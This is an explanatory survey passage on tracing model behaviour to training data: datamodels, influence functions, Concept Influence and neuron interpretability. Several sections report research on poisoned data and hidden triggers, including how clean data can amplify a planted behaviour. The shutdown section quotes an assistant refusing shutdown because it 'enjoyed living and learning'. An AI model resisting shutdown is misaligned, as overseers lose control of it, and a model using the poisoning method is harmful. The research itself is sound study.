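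Leaving out one image at a time gives each near-duplicate an effect of 0.1, although removing both has an effect of 0.9. A datamodel fitted to random halves averages over cases in which the other image is present and cases in which it is absent, so it gives each near-duplicate a weight of about (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45, and the two weights add up to the right total. But it also gives each complementary image a weight of about (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45, so its additive weights don't distinguish the two pairs, even though the images in them interact in opposite ways.

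Larger groups of duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose ten training images are near-copies and any one of them is enough to produce the same prediction. A random half of the data lacks all ten only about once in a thousand draws, so a datamodel fitted to random halves has almost no data on what happens without them and gives each a weight near zero. A random tenth of the data lacks all ten about 35% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues found something like this in CIFAR-10, where datamodels fitted to 10% subsets sometimes identified near-duplicates of a test photograph that those fitted to 50% subsets did not. They suggest that small subsets are better for measuring the effects of large groups, and large subsets for measuring those of a few particular images. The weights therefore depend on the size of the subsets as well as on the network and the data.

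Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, give a case in which the linear datamodeling score breaks down. The training data is split into four groups, and the network gives the right answer exactly when it was trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group's Shapley value is 1/4, so adding the values predicts 1/2 for every choice of two groups, but four of the six choices succeed and two fail. The predictions are all equal, so there is no ranking to correlate and the score is undefined, even though the four Shapley values are exactly right.

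They also measured the loss in retraining experiments. In one with eight groups of training data, a datamodel that allowed interactions predicted the ranking of outcomes with a correlation of 0.74. When they reduced it to one Shapley value per group and added the values up, the correlation fell to 0.39, close to the 0.34 of a purely additive datamodel. By the standard score, the two datamodels look almost equally good, although the one with interactions predicts far better.

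How much interactions between groups matter depends on the data. Heidari and colleagues' datamodel adds up a few products, each containing one simple term per group, so a single product can represent an effect that needs many groups at once. On a reasoning task designed to contain strong interactions, it cut the unexplained share of the variation from 67% to 9%. When they fine-tuned a language model on made-up facts about people, R² rose from 0.58 to 0.67, a modest gain given how much the figures varied between splits of the data. For ordinary photographs and random halves of the training set, the additive datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues already worked well. Additivity is a reasonable approximation for random changes to a large, varied collection, but a poor one for questions about particular groups, which are often the questions people ask. Research on groups often assumes additivity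 anyway, as Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Data Attribution*.

### Interactions among CIFAR-10 images

Butler and colleagues looked for interactions directly by applying ProxySPEX, their tree-based search for word combinations, to the 300,000 retrained networks from the original datamodels work. They used it to explain the margin on each of 60 test photographs, six from each class, and converted the results into "all present" interactions.

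Whether an interaction counts as synergy or redundancy depends on the classes of the images in the group, because images from the test photograph's own class tend to raise the margin and images from other classes tend to lower it. When all the images came from the photograph's class, Butler and colleagues counted a positive interaction as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. When at least one image came from another class, they did the reverse. They then picked the strongest interaction of each kind for each photograph.

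The redundant pairs were mostly images that closely resembled each other and the test photograph. The synergistic groups often combined images with different characteristics, sometimes from different classes. Butler and colleagues call the sorting rule a heuristic and point out that it failed for one frog photograph, where the pair it labelled synergistic consists of bird images that are redundant with each other.

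This evidence consists of examples. Butler and colleagues do not report how well the interactions predict the outcome of retraining on new subsets, and they did not retrain with the chosen pairs removed. Such a check would be useful because the 50,000 training images form about 1.25 billion pairs, so the strongest pair for any photograph may rank first partly by luck. The number of runs was also small for the size of the problem, at 0.38 n log₂ n for n images, compared with 2 to 8 times n log₂ n in the experiments on text. And if the networks were as noisy as those that Vary and colleagues measured, about three quarters of the variation in a single network's margin came from the randomness of training. The redundant pairs are believable because the images look alike, but it is harder to judge by eye whether two different images work together.

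### Clean data that brings out a hidden behaviour

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, studied language models trained on poisoned data, meaning examples planted to give a model a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. They found that in some settings, mixing in clean data strengthened the poison's effect, although clean data is usually expected to weaken it or leave it unchanged.

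One experiment tested a harmless behaviour, answering in German. A small model fine-tuned only on the planted examples never did so. A model fine-tuned on the same examples plus many clean ones answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present, and never otherwise. The extra training steps did not cause this, because training on the planted examples alone for as many steps still produced no German. The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits and, more weakly, with misaligned behaviour.

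Clarke and colleagues suggest that the planted examples are ambiguous. All of them involve the same kind of task and contain the trigger, so they do not show which of the two goes with the behaviour. Training links the behaviour to the task, so it never appears in ordinary conversations, which do not involve that task. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, which rules out the task and leaves the trigger. Clean data that did not resemble the planted examples had much less effect, and often none. A simple regression with one variable for the task and one for the trigger reproduces the general shape of the results, though Clarke and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis.

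The language models were small, the researchers constructed the poisoned data themselves, and they did not test the effect in pretraining. In some settings, a large enough number of planted examples worked without any clean data. So the finding shows that the effect can happen, but not how often it happens in real training sets.

With the planted examples as one group and the clean examples as the other, the interaction formula gives 72 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 72 percentage points, so the entire effect is interaction. Testing each group separately would suggest that both are harmless, and adding the two results would predict no German. Shapley values would divide the credit equally, with 36 points for each group. This is correct in the sense that removing either group removes the behaviour, but it is little help for finding which examples were planted. The planted examples' 36 points also would not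 apply in another training set, since these examples contribute nothing without the clean data.

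## Tracing a language model's output to its training text

Retraining a large language model without each document in turn is not feasible, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result from the finished model. The statistician Frank Hampel published the idea in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights, compared with 300 million in the largest earlier case.

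In one example, an AI assistant was told it was about to be shut down and asked for its consent. It refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. The answer alone does not show whether the model was copying a passage, imitating robots in fiction or doing something closer to planning. Knowing which training texts made the answer more likely would help to distinguish these explanations.

### From one example to a formula

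Let J be the average loss over N training examples and w the list of the network's weights. The derivation shows what happens if one example, m, counts slightly more than the others in training.

1. Training ends at weights where J is as low as possible, so the gradient of J is zero there.
2. Add a small extra amount ε of example m's loss. The quantity to minimise is now J + ε × (loss on m), and its lowest point lies a short distance Δ away from the old one.
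3. The gradient of the new quantity must be zero at the new lowest point. Close to the old point, the gradient of J is approximately HΔ, where H is the curvature matrix (or Hessian), which records how fast the gradient changes as each weight moves. With g standing for the gradient of the loss on m, this gives HΔ + εg ≈ 0.
4. Solving for the shift in the weights gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹g.
5. An output f, such as the log-probability of an answer, changes by its own gradient times that shift:

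change in f ≈ −ε × (gradient of f) · H⁻¹ · g

The gradient g measures how the example's loss changes with the weights. The inverse matrix H⁻¹ converts g into a change in the weights, which is large in directions where the loss curves gently and small where it curves sharply. The gradient of f then converts the change in the weights into a change in the output. Removing an example corresponds to ε = −1/N, because each example's loss is multiplied by 1/N in the average.

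Even in a model with a single weight w, the formula can predict the right direction of change but the wrong size. The model is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and its loss on each number z is (w − z)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so w = 3. When the 6 is removed, the gradient of its loss is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, the curvature of J is 2, and ε is −1/3. The formula predicts a shift of −(−1/3) × (1/2) × (−6) = −1, which would lower w to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 would lower it to their mean, 1.5.

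The formula measures how fast w first moves as the 6 counts for less, and assumes this speed stays constant until the 6 is gone. But w speeds up, because the other two numbers make up a growing share of the total weight. For a mean of N numbers, the predicted shift is (N − 1)/N of the true one, which is two thirds here and 99.9% for a thousand numbers.

Influence scores predict the effect of removing several training examples by adding up the predictions for each one. Removing both the 2 and the 6 leaves 1, a shift of −2, but the separate predictions, +1/3 and −1, add up to −2/3. They therefore miss interactions between examples, just as additive datamodels do.

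### Inverting a matrix too large to store

H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 52 billion weights it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width.

Neural networks also violate the assumptions of the derivation. Many settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and H has no inverse. Engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, so the curvature can be negative. Grosse and colleagues replaced H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights and never has negative curvature. They also added a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction.

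The formula requires only the product of the inverse matrix and one gradient. An older method, LiSSA, approximates this product iteratively. It often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and the whole process must be repeated for every new output. EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) instead builds an approximation of G that is easy to invert.

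1. It ignores curvature between different layers, which leaves one separate block of the matrix per layer.
2. Consider a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs. It has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries. The gradient for each weight is the activation coming in multiplied by the gradient at the output it feeds. EK-FAC treats these two quantities as statistically independent, and the block reduces to a 1,000 × 1,000 table for the inputs and a 4,000 × 4,000 table for the outputs. Together they have 17 million entries, and inverting the two tables inverts the block.
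3. The independence assumption is crude, so EK-FAC corrects it. It keeps the directions in weight space that the two tables imply, but measures the curvature along each direction from the network's gradients. Inverting the damped matrix then only takes a division by (curvature + λ) in each direction.

Researchers fit EK-FAC once per model, after which each new output takes a few matrix multiplications. EK-FAC leaves out any effect that depends on several layers changing together. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the neuron layers, which hold most of the weights, and treated the attention heads as fixed.

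Computing a gradient for every text in the training corpus would still take as much computation as training the model. One shortcut was to keep only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the output, but this favours shared wording over shared meaning. For most of the analysis they instead compressed the gradients of many outputs until hundreds fitted in memory, then compared each training passage with all of them at once. They searched at least 10 million passages of 512 word fragments each, which is only a fraction of the corpus.

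### What the influential texts had in common

Grosse and colleagues studied four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights, according to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023). For each prompt and answer, they ranked training passages by how much an extra copy in the training data would raise the log-probability of the answer. The clearest pattern was that the top passages for larger models were related in meaning to the prompt and answer, while those for the smallest model shared words with them.

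| Output | Influential text, 810 million weights | Influential text, 52 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to be shut down | passages sharing phrases such as "continue existing" | fiction in which the computer Hal pleads with a ship's crew |
| Sum about selling clips | legal text about clips on an elevator | worked example about average numbers of friends |
| Joke about Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | item about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions | satire about Brexit |
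| Search algorithm with disguised variable names | text repeating the letters A, B and C | the same algorithm in another programming language |

A more controlled test started with the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown answer and for one other output. Both outputs were translated into Korean and Turkish, and the influence of the same English passages was measured again. Their influence on the translations was close to zero in the smallest model and grew with model size. For simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation, even the smallest model's most influential passages usually contained the answer.

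The table shows selected passages, some of which ranked second or third. Grosse and colleagues also set aside passages whose influence came from only a few word fragments, because these passages often looked irrelevant. The researchers could not tell whether this was an error in the method or a real effect. The lists therefore look tidier than a ranking by raw score would. Paid readers who saw only the outputs and the top passages judged most of the passages relevant.

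Influence was also spread over many texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. An influence of 1 would mean one extra copy of a passage makes the whole answer about 2.7 times as likely. In the eight cases Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, no passage reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1. They found no clear case of the model copying an ordinary answer from a training text. To check that the method could detect copying, they tested six famous quotations, including the opening of the Gettysburg Address, and the most influential passages always contained the exact text.

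For the shutdown answer, the most influential texts in the largest model were mostly science fiction about humanlike machines. For answers in which the assistant played a power-seeking AI, they were mostly articles about the dangers of powerful AI. Grosse and colleagues take this as weak evidence for imitation over planning. It is weak because, if a model had learned to plan from thousands of texts, each text would have a tiny influence and none would stand out. The answers also came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the models in the study had only been pretrained. The results therefore concern how a model became able to give such answers, and are little evidence of why the assistant gave them.

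Because EK-FAC handles layers in separate blocks, the influence can also be divided among them. The layers' shares were nearly equal when averaged over 50 outputs, but they varied between individual outputs. Influence on famous quotations and simple facts was mostly in the upper layers, and influence on arithmetic, code and translation was mostly in the middle ones. When Grosse and colleagues counted only the middle layers, the most influential passages had a more abstract connection to the output. Many earlier researchers used only the last layer to save computation, so they probably missed these connections.

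The most surprising result was that a passage's influence depended on its word order. The most influential passages for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mentioned the office before the name. To test this, Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial passages about an invented country whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. Passages with the office first had high influence on the matching sentence, even when reworded. Passages with the name first had much less, and deleting the office from them made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Order also mattered in translation. In one example, English text followed by Mandarin had an influence of 0.116, which fell to 0.030 when the order was reversed, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

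They suggest that a transformer processes words it has read in its lower layers and produces the words it predicts in its upper layers. What it learns for one of these tasks would then not carry over to the other. This result comes from a formula that estimates the effects of small changes around the final weights, so models might still learn to reverse facts over a full training run.

### When retraining disagrees with the formula

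Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) had already compared influence functions with retraining in small networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They removed one training image at a time, continued training briefly from the finished weights and compared the change in loss with the change the influence function predicted. The table gives the rank correlation between the two changes for the test image with the highest loss, in networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

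| Network, from shallow to deep | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 2,600 weights | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Each figure comes from one test image and 40 training images, so the exact values mean little, but agreement clearly falls with depth. Agreement also depended on training settings. In a tiny network, the correlation was 0.97 with the penalty and 0.51 without it, but for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 it was higher without the penalty, at 0.69.

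On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. Retraining was a poor benchmark here, because when Basu and colleagues continued training without removing any images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single image. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined these experiments and the metrics that researchers use to validate influence functions.

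A more constructive reply came from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. They split the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

- Starting point: retraining usually begins from random weights, while the formula describes a small move from the finished ones.
- Damping: the constant λ acts as a penalty on moving away from the finished weights.
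- Unfinished training: if training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer, which has nothing to do with the missing example.
- Linearisation: the formula assumes that the weights keep moving at the same rate, which is the whole of the error in the case of 1, 2 and 6.
- Solver error: the program only approximates the product with the inverse matrix.

The starting point, damping and unfinished training caused most of the disagreement. For most networks, linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula accurately answers a different question, which they called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights that minimise

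drift in the outputs on the training data + ε × (loss on example m) + (λ/2) × (distance from the finished weights)²

The drift term is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the network's outputs have moved from those of the finished model. For squared error, it is the squared difference between old and new outputs. At ε = 0 the finished weights are the best solution by definition, even if training stopped early. The PBRF therefore describes what happens if the model learns or unlearns one example while changing its other answers as little as possible. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to choose directions for pushing a model's activations, points out that the damped formula gives the exact influence for this problem.

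Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF as their benchmark. On small networks and on the 810-million-weight language model, EK-FAC's scores correlated with it about as well as LiSSA's did, and better than a plain dot product of the two gradients, which ignores curvature. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey also reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as the replacement.

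This settles part of the dispute, because a precise target lets researchers measure whether a new approximation is better. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. But people who ask where a model's behaviour came from usually want to know what the model would have been like if it had never seen the text. The PBRF starts from a model that has already seen it, so it cannot represent changes such as a circuit never forming. Grosse and colleagues left open how well it captures the kinds of learning that interest them most.

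### Language models and a simpler competitor

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave a mostly negative answer in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two language models with about 7 billion weights, Llama 2 and Mistral, on mixtures of examples where they knew which ones should matter. They compared three gradient-based methods (LiSSA, a faster relative called DataInf, and the plain dot product) with representation matching, which ranks training examples by how similar their activations are to those of the output. The table shows how often the top-ranked example belonged to the expected group, as a range over the two models.

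| Expected group | Gradient-based methods | Representation matching |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 83–95% | 98–100% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0–21% | 96–98% |
| Examples with the same hidden trigger, one trigger in use | 72–82% | 100% |
| Examples with the same hidden trigger, five in use | 16–43% | 96–100% |
| Sentences expressing the same emotion | 27–44% | 89–92% |
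| Sums of the same type | 94–99% | 100% |

Representation matching did less well on a stricter measure. When 8% of the data was harmful, its highest-ranked examples included only about half of the harmful ones for Llama 2 and 16% for Mistral, but the gradient-based methods found no more than 14%.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The curvature matrix of a fine-tuned language model is nearly flat in most directions, so adding damping makes its inverse almost the same in every direction, and the formula reduces to the plain dot product. The methods also depend on how far training has converged, which is hard to judge. Finally, the formula tracks changes in weights, which may not reflect changes in behaviour. Harmful and benign fine-tuning moved Llama 2's weights by the same distance, 0.13, but the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.24% to 91% after harmful fine-tuning and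 stayed below 1% after benign fine-tuning.

These arguments are weaker evidence than the table. Equal distances do not show that the weights moved in the same direction, which matters because the formula multiplies the movement by the gradient of the output. An inverse that is uniform in most directions can differ greatly in the few that have high curvature, and gradients tend to point along those few because the Gauss-Newton matrix is itself an average over gradients. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, and Grosse and colleagues had found that including curvature gave clearly better scores than the plain dot product.

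A larger problem is that the test treats an example as influential if it belongs to the same group as the output, which is the kind of similarity that representation matching looks for. Park and colleagues made the same objection to judging attributions by eye. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in one test by fine-tuning new models on only the examples that each method selected. Models trained on the examples chosen by representation matching did better on the emotion task and on a grammar task, and all the methods did about equally well on the sums. Representation matching, the simpler method, therefore deserves its lead for picking useful fine-tuning data. The test is weaker evidence about how the methods would perform on a corpus in which nobody knows beforehand which texts belong together.

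### Sampling nearby models

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the curvature matrix altogether. They consider a cloud of networks with slightly different weights that fit the training data about as well as the finished one. If the networks with a higher loss on a training example also tend to have a higher loss on the test example, the two are connected. The influence of example m on a quantity f is

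influence = −covariance of (loss on m) and f, over the cloud

For the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the cloud is a bell curve around 3 with a variance of 1/6. The covariance between (w − 6)² and w is −1, so the influence of the 6 on w is +1. Removing the 6 should lower w by 1, to 2, the same prediction as before. Kreer and colleagues proved that, for models with an invertible curvature matrix, the leading term of their influence measure is the classical formula. That formula breaks down for networks with flat directions, but the covariance still exists.

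The method samples the cloud of nearby weights by continuing training from the finished weights while adding random noise and pulling them back towards the starting point. It records the loss on every example of interest at each sampled point. The method works for any kind of layer, including attention heads, and can compare individual word fragments. In Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, it linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

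Kreer and colleagues tested the predictions with the linear datamodeling score, which checks them against actual retraining. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, their method did about as well as EK-FAC. It scored slightly higher with small sets of training images and slightly lower, within the margin of error, with larger ones. Both methods beat Park and colleagues' TRAK and the plain dot product. But EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small network and more accurate on Pythia 14M, a very small language model.

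On the largest Pythia models, the sampling method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. The comparison used only 400 training passages and 18 outputs, which favours sampling, because EK-FAC needs many queries to make up for the time spent fitting its matrices. Nobody checked the sampling method's accuracy on these models, because retraining them would have taken too much compute. Its results also depend on settings that Kreer and colleagues say are poorly understood for language models, such as the strength of the pull towards the starting point.

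### Attributing a trait instead of an answer

All of these methods start from a particular output. Someone worried that a model has become cruel or sycophantic has no single output to trace, and the training texts that match any one answer may simply share its vocabulary. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses a direction v in a layer's activations that stands for a trait. A probe finds this direction, much as TCAV finds one for "striped". The paper replaces the gradient of the output in the formula with the gradient of the activation along v. The result estimates how much each training example pushed the model towards the trait.

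Two faster methods follow if one drops the curvature matrix and the details of how a change in weights reaches the activations:

- Projection difference takes the activations for the answer in the training data, subtracts those for the answer the model would have given by itself, and measures what is left along v.
- The vector filter skips the subtraction and measures how strongly the training answer alone activates v.

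For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, an ordinary influence function 1,161, projection difference 142 and the vector filter 57. The times for the first two exclude computing the inverse curvature matrix, which both methods need beforehand.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Their four datasets contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to maths problems, each mixed with an equal number of benign examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on each dataset, and another language model scored its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. They then ranked the training examples with each method and retrained the model, once without the top-ranked examples and once with only those.

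Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the evil score in every setting, and keeping only those examples raised it. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Results were broadly similar for Llama 3.1 8B and for sycophancy. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a much more "evil" model than training on everything. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report a score of about 1 after training on the full mixture and around 10 after training on the selected part.

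Any method that separated the bad examples from the benign ones would have produced some of this rise, since half of the full mixture was benign. But some bad examples had a stronger effect than others, and the ranking helped to find them. The retraining also guards against a weakness of TCAV, whose directions may not mean what their labels suggest. The judge scored the model's answers without using the direction v, so selecting examples by v should not have changed the scores so consistently if v had been unrelated to the trait.

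An earlier study, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), found that no small set of examples was critical for a network to learn a concept. Both findings can be true, because a small set may be enough to produce a trait even if many other examples could also produce it, as with the near-duplicate photographs of a white cat.

The faster methods did well when the bad data resembled the behaviour under test, as the opinions and the medical advice did. On the faulty maths, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, probably because a wrong sum does not resemble evil behaviour. Calculating how an example would change the weights matters most in such cases.

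Kowal and colleagues also traced an answer that was mainly about violent revenge but mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws in passing. They grouped the training data with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's activations into recognisable learned features. Ordinary influence functions picked out groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence picked out groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

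The last test used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which roughly 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on all of the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result, as training on only the 5% of conversations it ranked safest produced the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The compute-heavy gradient calculations brought no advantage on ordinary data of this kind.

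## Describing single neurons in words

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, arranged in 48 layers of 6,400. Researchers have twice tried to describe these neurons in plain English. In 2023 they judged about 1.7% of them interpretable. In 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the first attempt, estimated from a random sample of 500 that about 70% were. The neurons had not changed, so the difference must come from better tools or a different idea of what counts as an explanation.

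### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, because no team could read through example texts for that many. For each neuron, GPT-4 saw passages of text with the neuron's activation (how strongly it fired) beside each word fragment. It did not see GPT-2 XL's weights. Here is the procedure for an invented neuron.

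1. Explain. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on a large body of text and collect the passages on which the neuron fired most strongly. They show some of these to GPT-4, with the activations rescaled to run from 0 to 10. The high numbers fall on "dough", "loaf" and "yeast", and GPT-4 writes "words about baking bread".
2. Simulate. GPT-4 starts afresh with only that description and a new passage, and predicts the activation for each word.
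3. Score. The researchers compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

| Word | Actual activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 |
| dough | 8 | 9 |
| rose | 6 | 1 |
| in | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| oven | 3 | 8 |

The correlation here is 0.68, so the simulation accounts for 46% (0.68 squared) of the variation in the neuron's activations. The simulator's predictions were too low for "rose" and too high for "oven". Perhaps the neuron responds to things that swell, and GPT-4's explanation was about bread because the passages that activated the neuron most happened to come from recipes.

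The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites the finding that the descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in only 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's neurons, or 1.7%. Cammarata has since called this the project's most generous measure. It used passages that mixed the text on which each neuron fired most strongly with random text, and far fewer neurons reached that threshold on random text alone. Descriptions written by people also scored poorly.

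A low score may mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad description, that it simulated a good one badly, or that the neuron has no short description. Many researchers already had reasons to believe the last of these.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. The famous example comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Geirhos and colleagues planted misleading visualisations. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) were mostly optimistic about reading networks neuron by neuron, but they found an InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The problem looked worse in language models. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

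The leading explanation was superposition. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, and most concepts are absent from most inputs, so several concepts may share the same neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts, where each concept is a different pair of activations.

Suppose the five concepts are the spokes of a wheel, 72 degrees apart, and "dog" is the spoke along which only the first neuron is active. The network detects a concept by measuring how far the current pair of activations lies along that concept's spoke. If only "dog" is present, the reading is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so a cutoff of 0.5 picks out the right concept. If both neighbours are present and "dog" is not, the reading for "dog" is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, and the network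 wrongly detects a dog. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. Anyone who studies the first neuron alone will find that it responds strongly to one concept, weakly to two others and negatively to the remaining two.

Superposition is one explanation of polysemanticity, but not the only one. A network with two neurons and two concepts has enough neurons to give each concept its own, but if the concepts lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons will still respond to both concepts. A comment under the Alignment Forum post gives another possible explanation, that the network uses concepts the researcher doesn't have. For example, someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see only a jumble in a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system.

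If superposition is the right explanation, the grouping of concepts in a neuron is nearly arbitrary. Studying single neurons would then be close to pointless, and researchers would first have to separate the concepts with a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, as much of the field went on to do.

### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata argued that he and others had misread the evidence. He now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

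He went back to the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron to look for one thing they might have in common, and proposed a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the same neuron responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. Rounded shapes push its activation the other way. It also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as the shared element, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

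One worry about this kind of rereading is that a clever person can find a common thread in almost any list. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on Cammarata's work, gives the invented example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy makes. Italy makes many other things too, so this link would mean little unless the neuron also fired on Italian products that were not on the list and ignored similar products from elsewhere. The V shape is a better explanation because it covers pool tables, which "cats and cars" would not predict, and excludes a dog's face, which "animals and vehicles" would include.

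Cammarata calls his general explanation recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. Another neuron mostly fired on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata expected an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

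The essay's most useful evidence concerns size, because the two theories make different predictions about it. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, a smaller network should have more jumbled neurons. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. The original network's last layer was almost entirely unreadable, which he blames on its architecture. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, he counts 99–100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable.

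This is evidence against superposition in image classifiers of this family. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to cover many more concepts, and for those he relies on audits.

### Poles, and three numbers that don't compare

The language-model audit counted neuron poles. In GPT-2 XL a neuron's activation is often slightly negative but never falls below about −0.17, so there is only one side to describe. Most newer language models compute an activation by multiplying two sums:

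activation = gate × second sum

The gate is close to zero when its inputs are unfavourable, which switches the neuron off, and positive when they are favourable. The second sum can have either sign, so with an open gate of 2.9, a second sum of +2 gives an activation of 5.8 and −2 gives −5.8. A strongly negative activation also affects the network, because the neuron then subtracts what it would add if the activation were positive. The texts that drive the activation far up form one pole of the neuron, and those that drive it far down form the other.

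In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was counted | neurons | neurons | neuron poles |
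| How many | all 307,200 | random sample of 500 | preliminary audits |
| Condition | simulation accounts for over half of the variation | one main meaning | one main job |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between the two GPT-2 XL figures, since a sample of 500 is accurate to about 4 percentage points either way. The difference in criteria explains much more. The 2023 test measured whether a written description could reproduce a neuron's activations word by word, including their strength, while the 2026 count covers neurons that have one main meaning. A neuron can easily meet the 2026 criterion and fail the 2023 test, as the bread neuron would if it really did respond to swelling. Modern tools probably contributed to the gap as well, but the size of their effect is unknown without scores for the new descriptions on the 2023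 test.

Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure. If 90% of poles pass and a neuron's two poles pass or fail independently, both pass in only about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9). A neuron with a different function at each pole has two functions, even though both of its poles count as clean.

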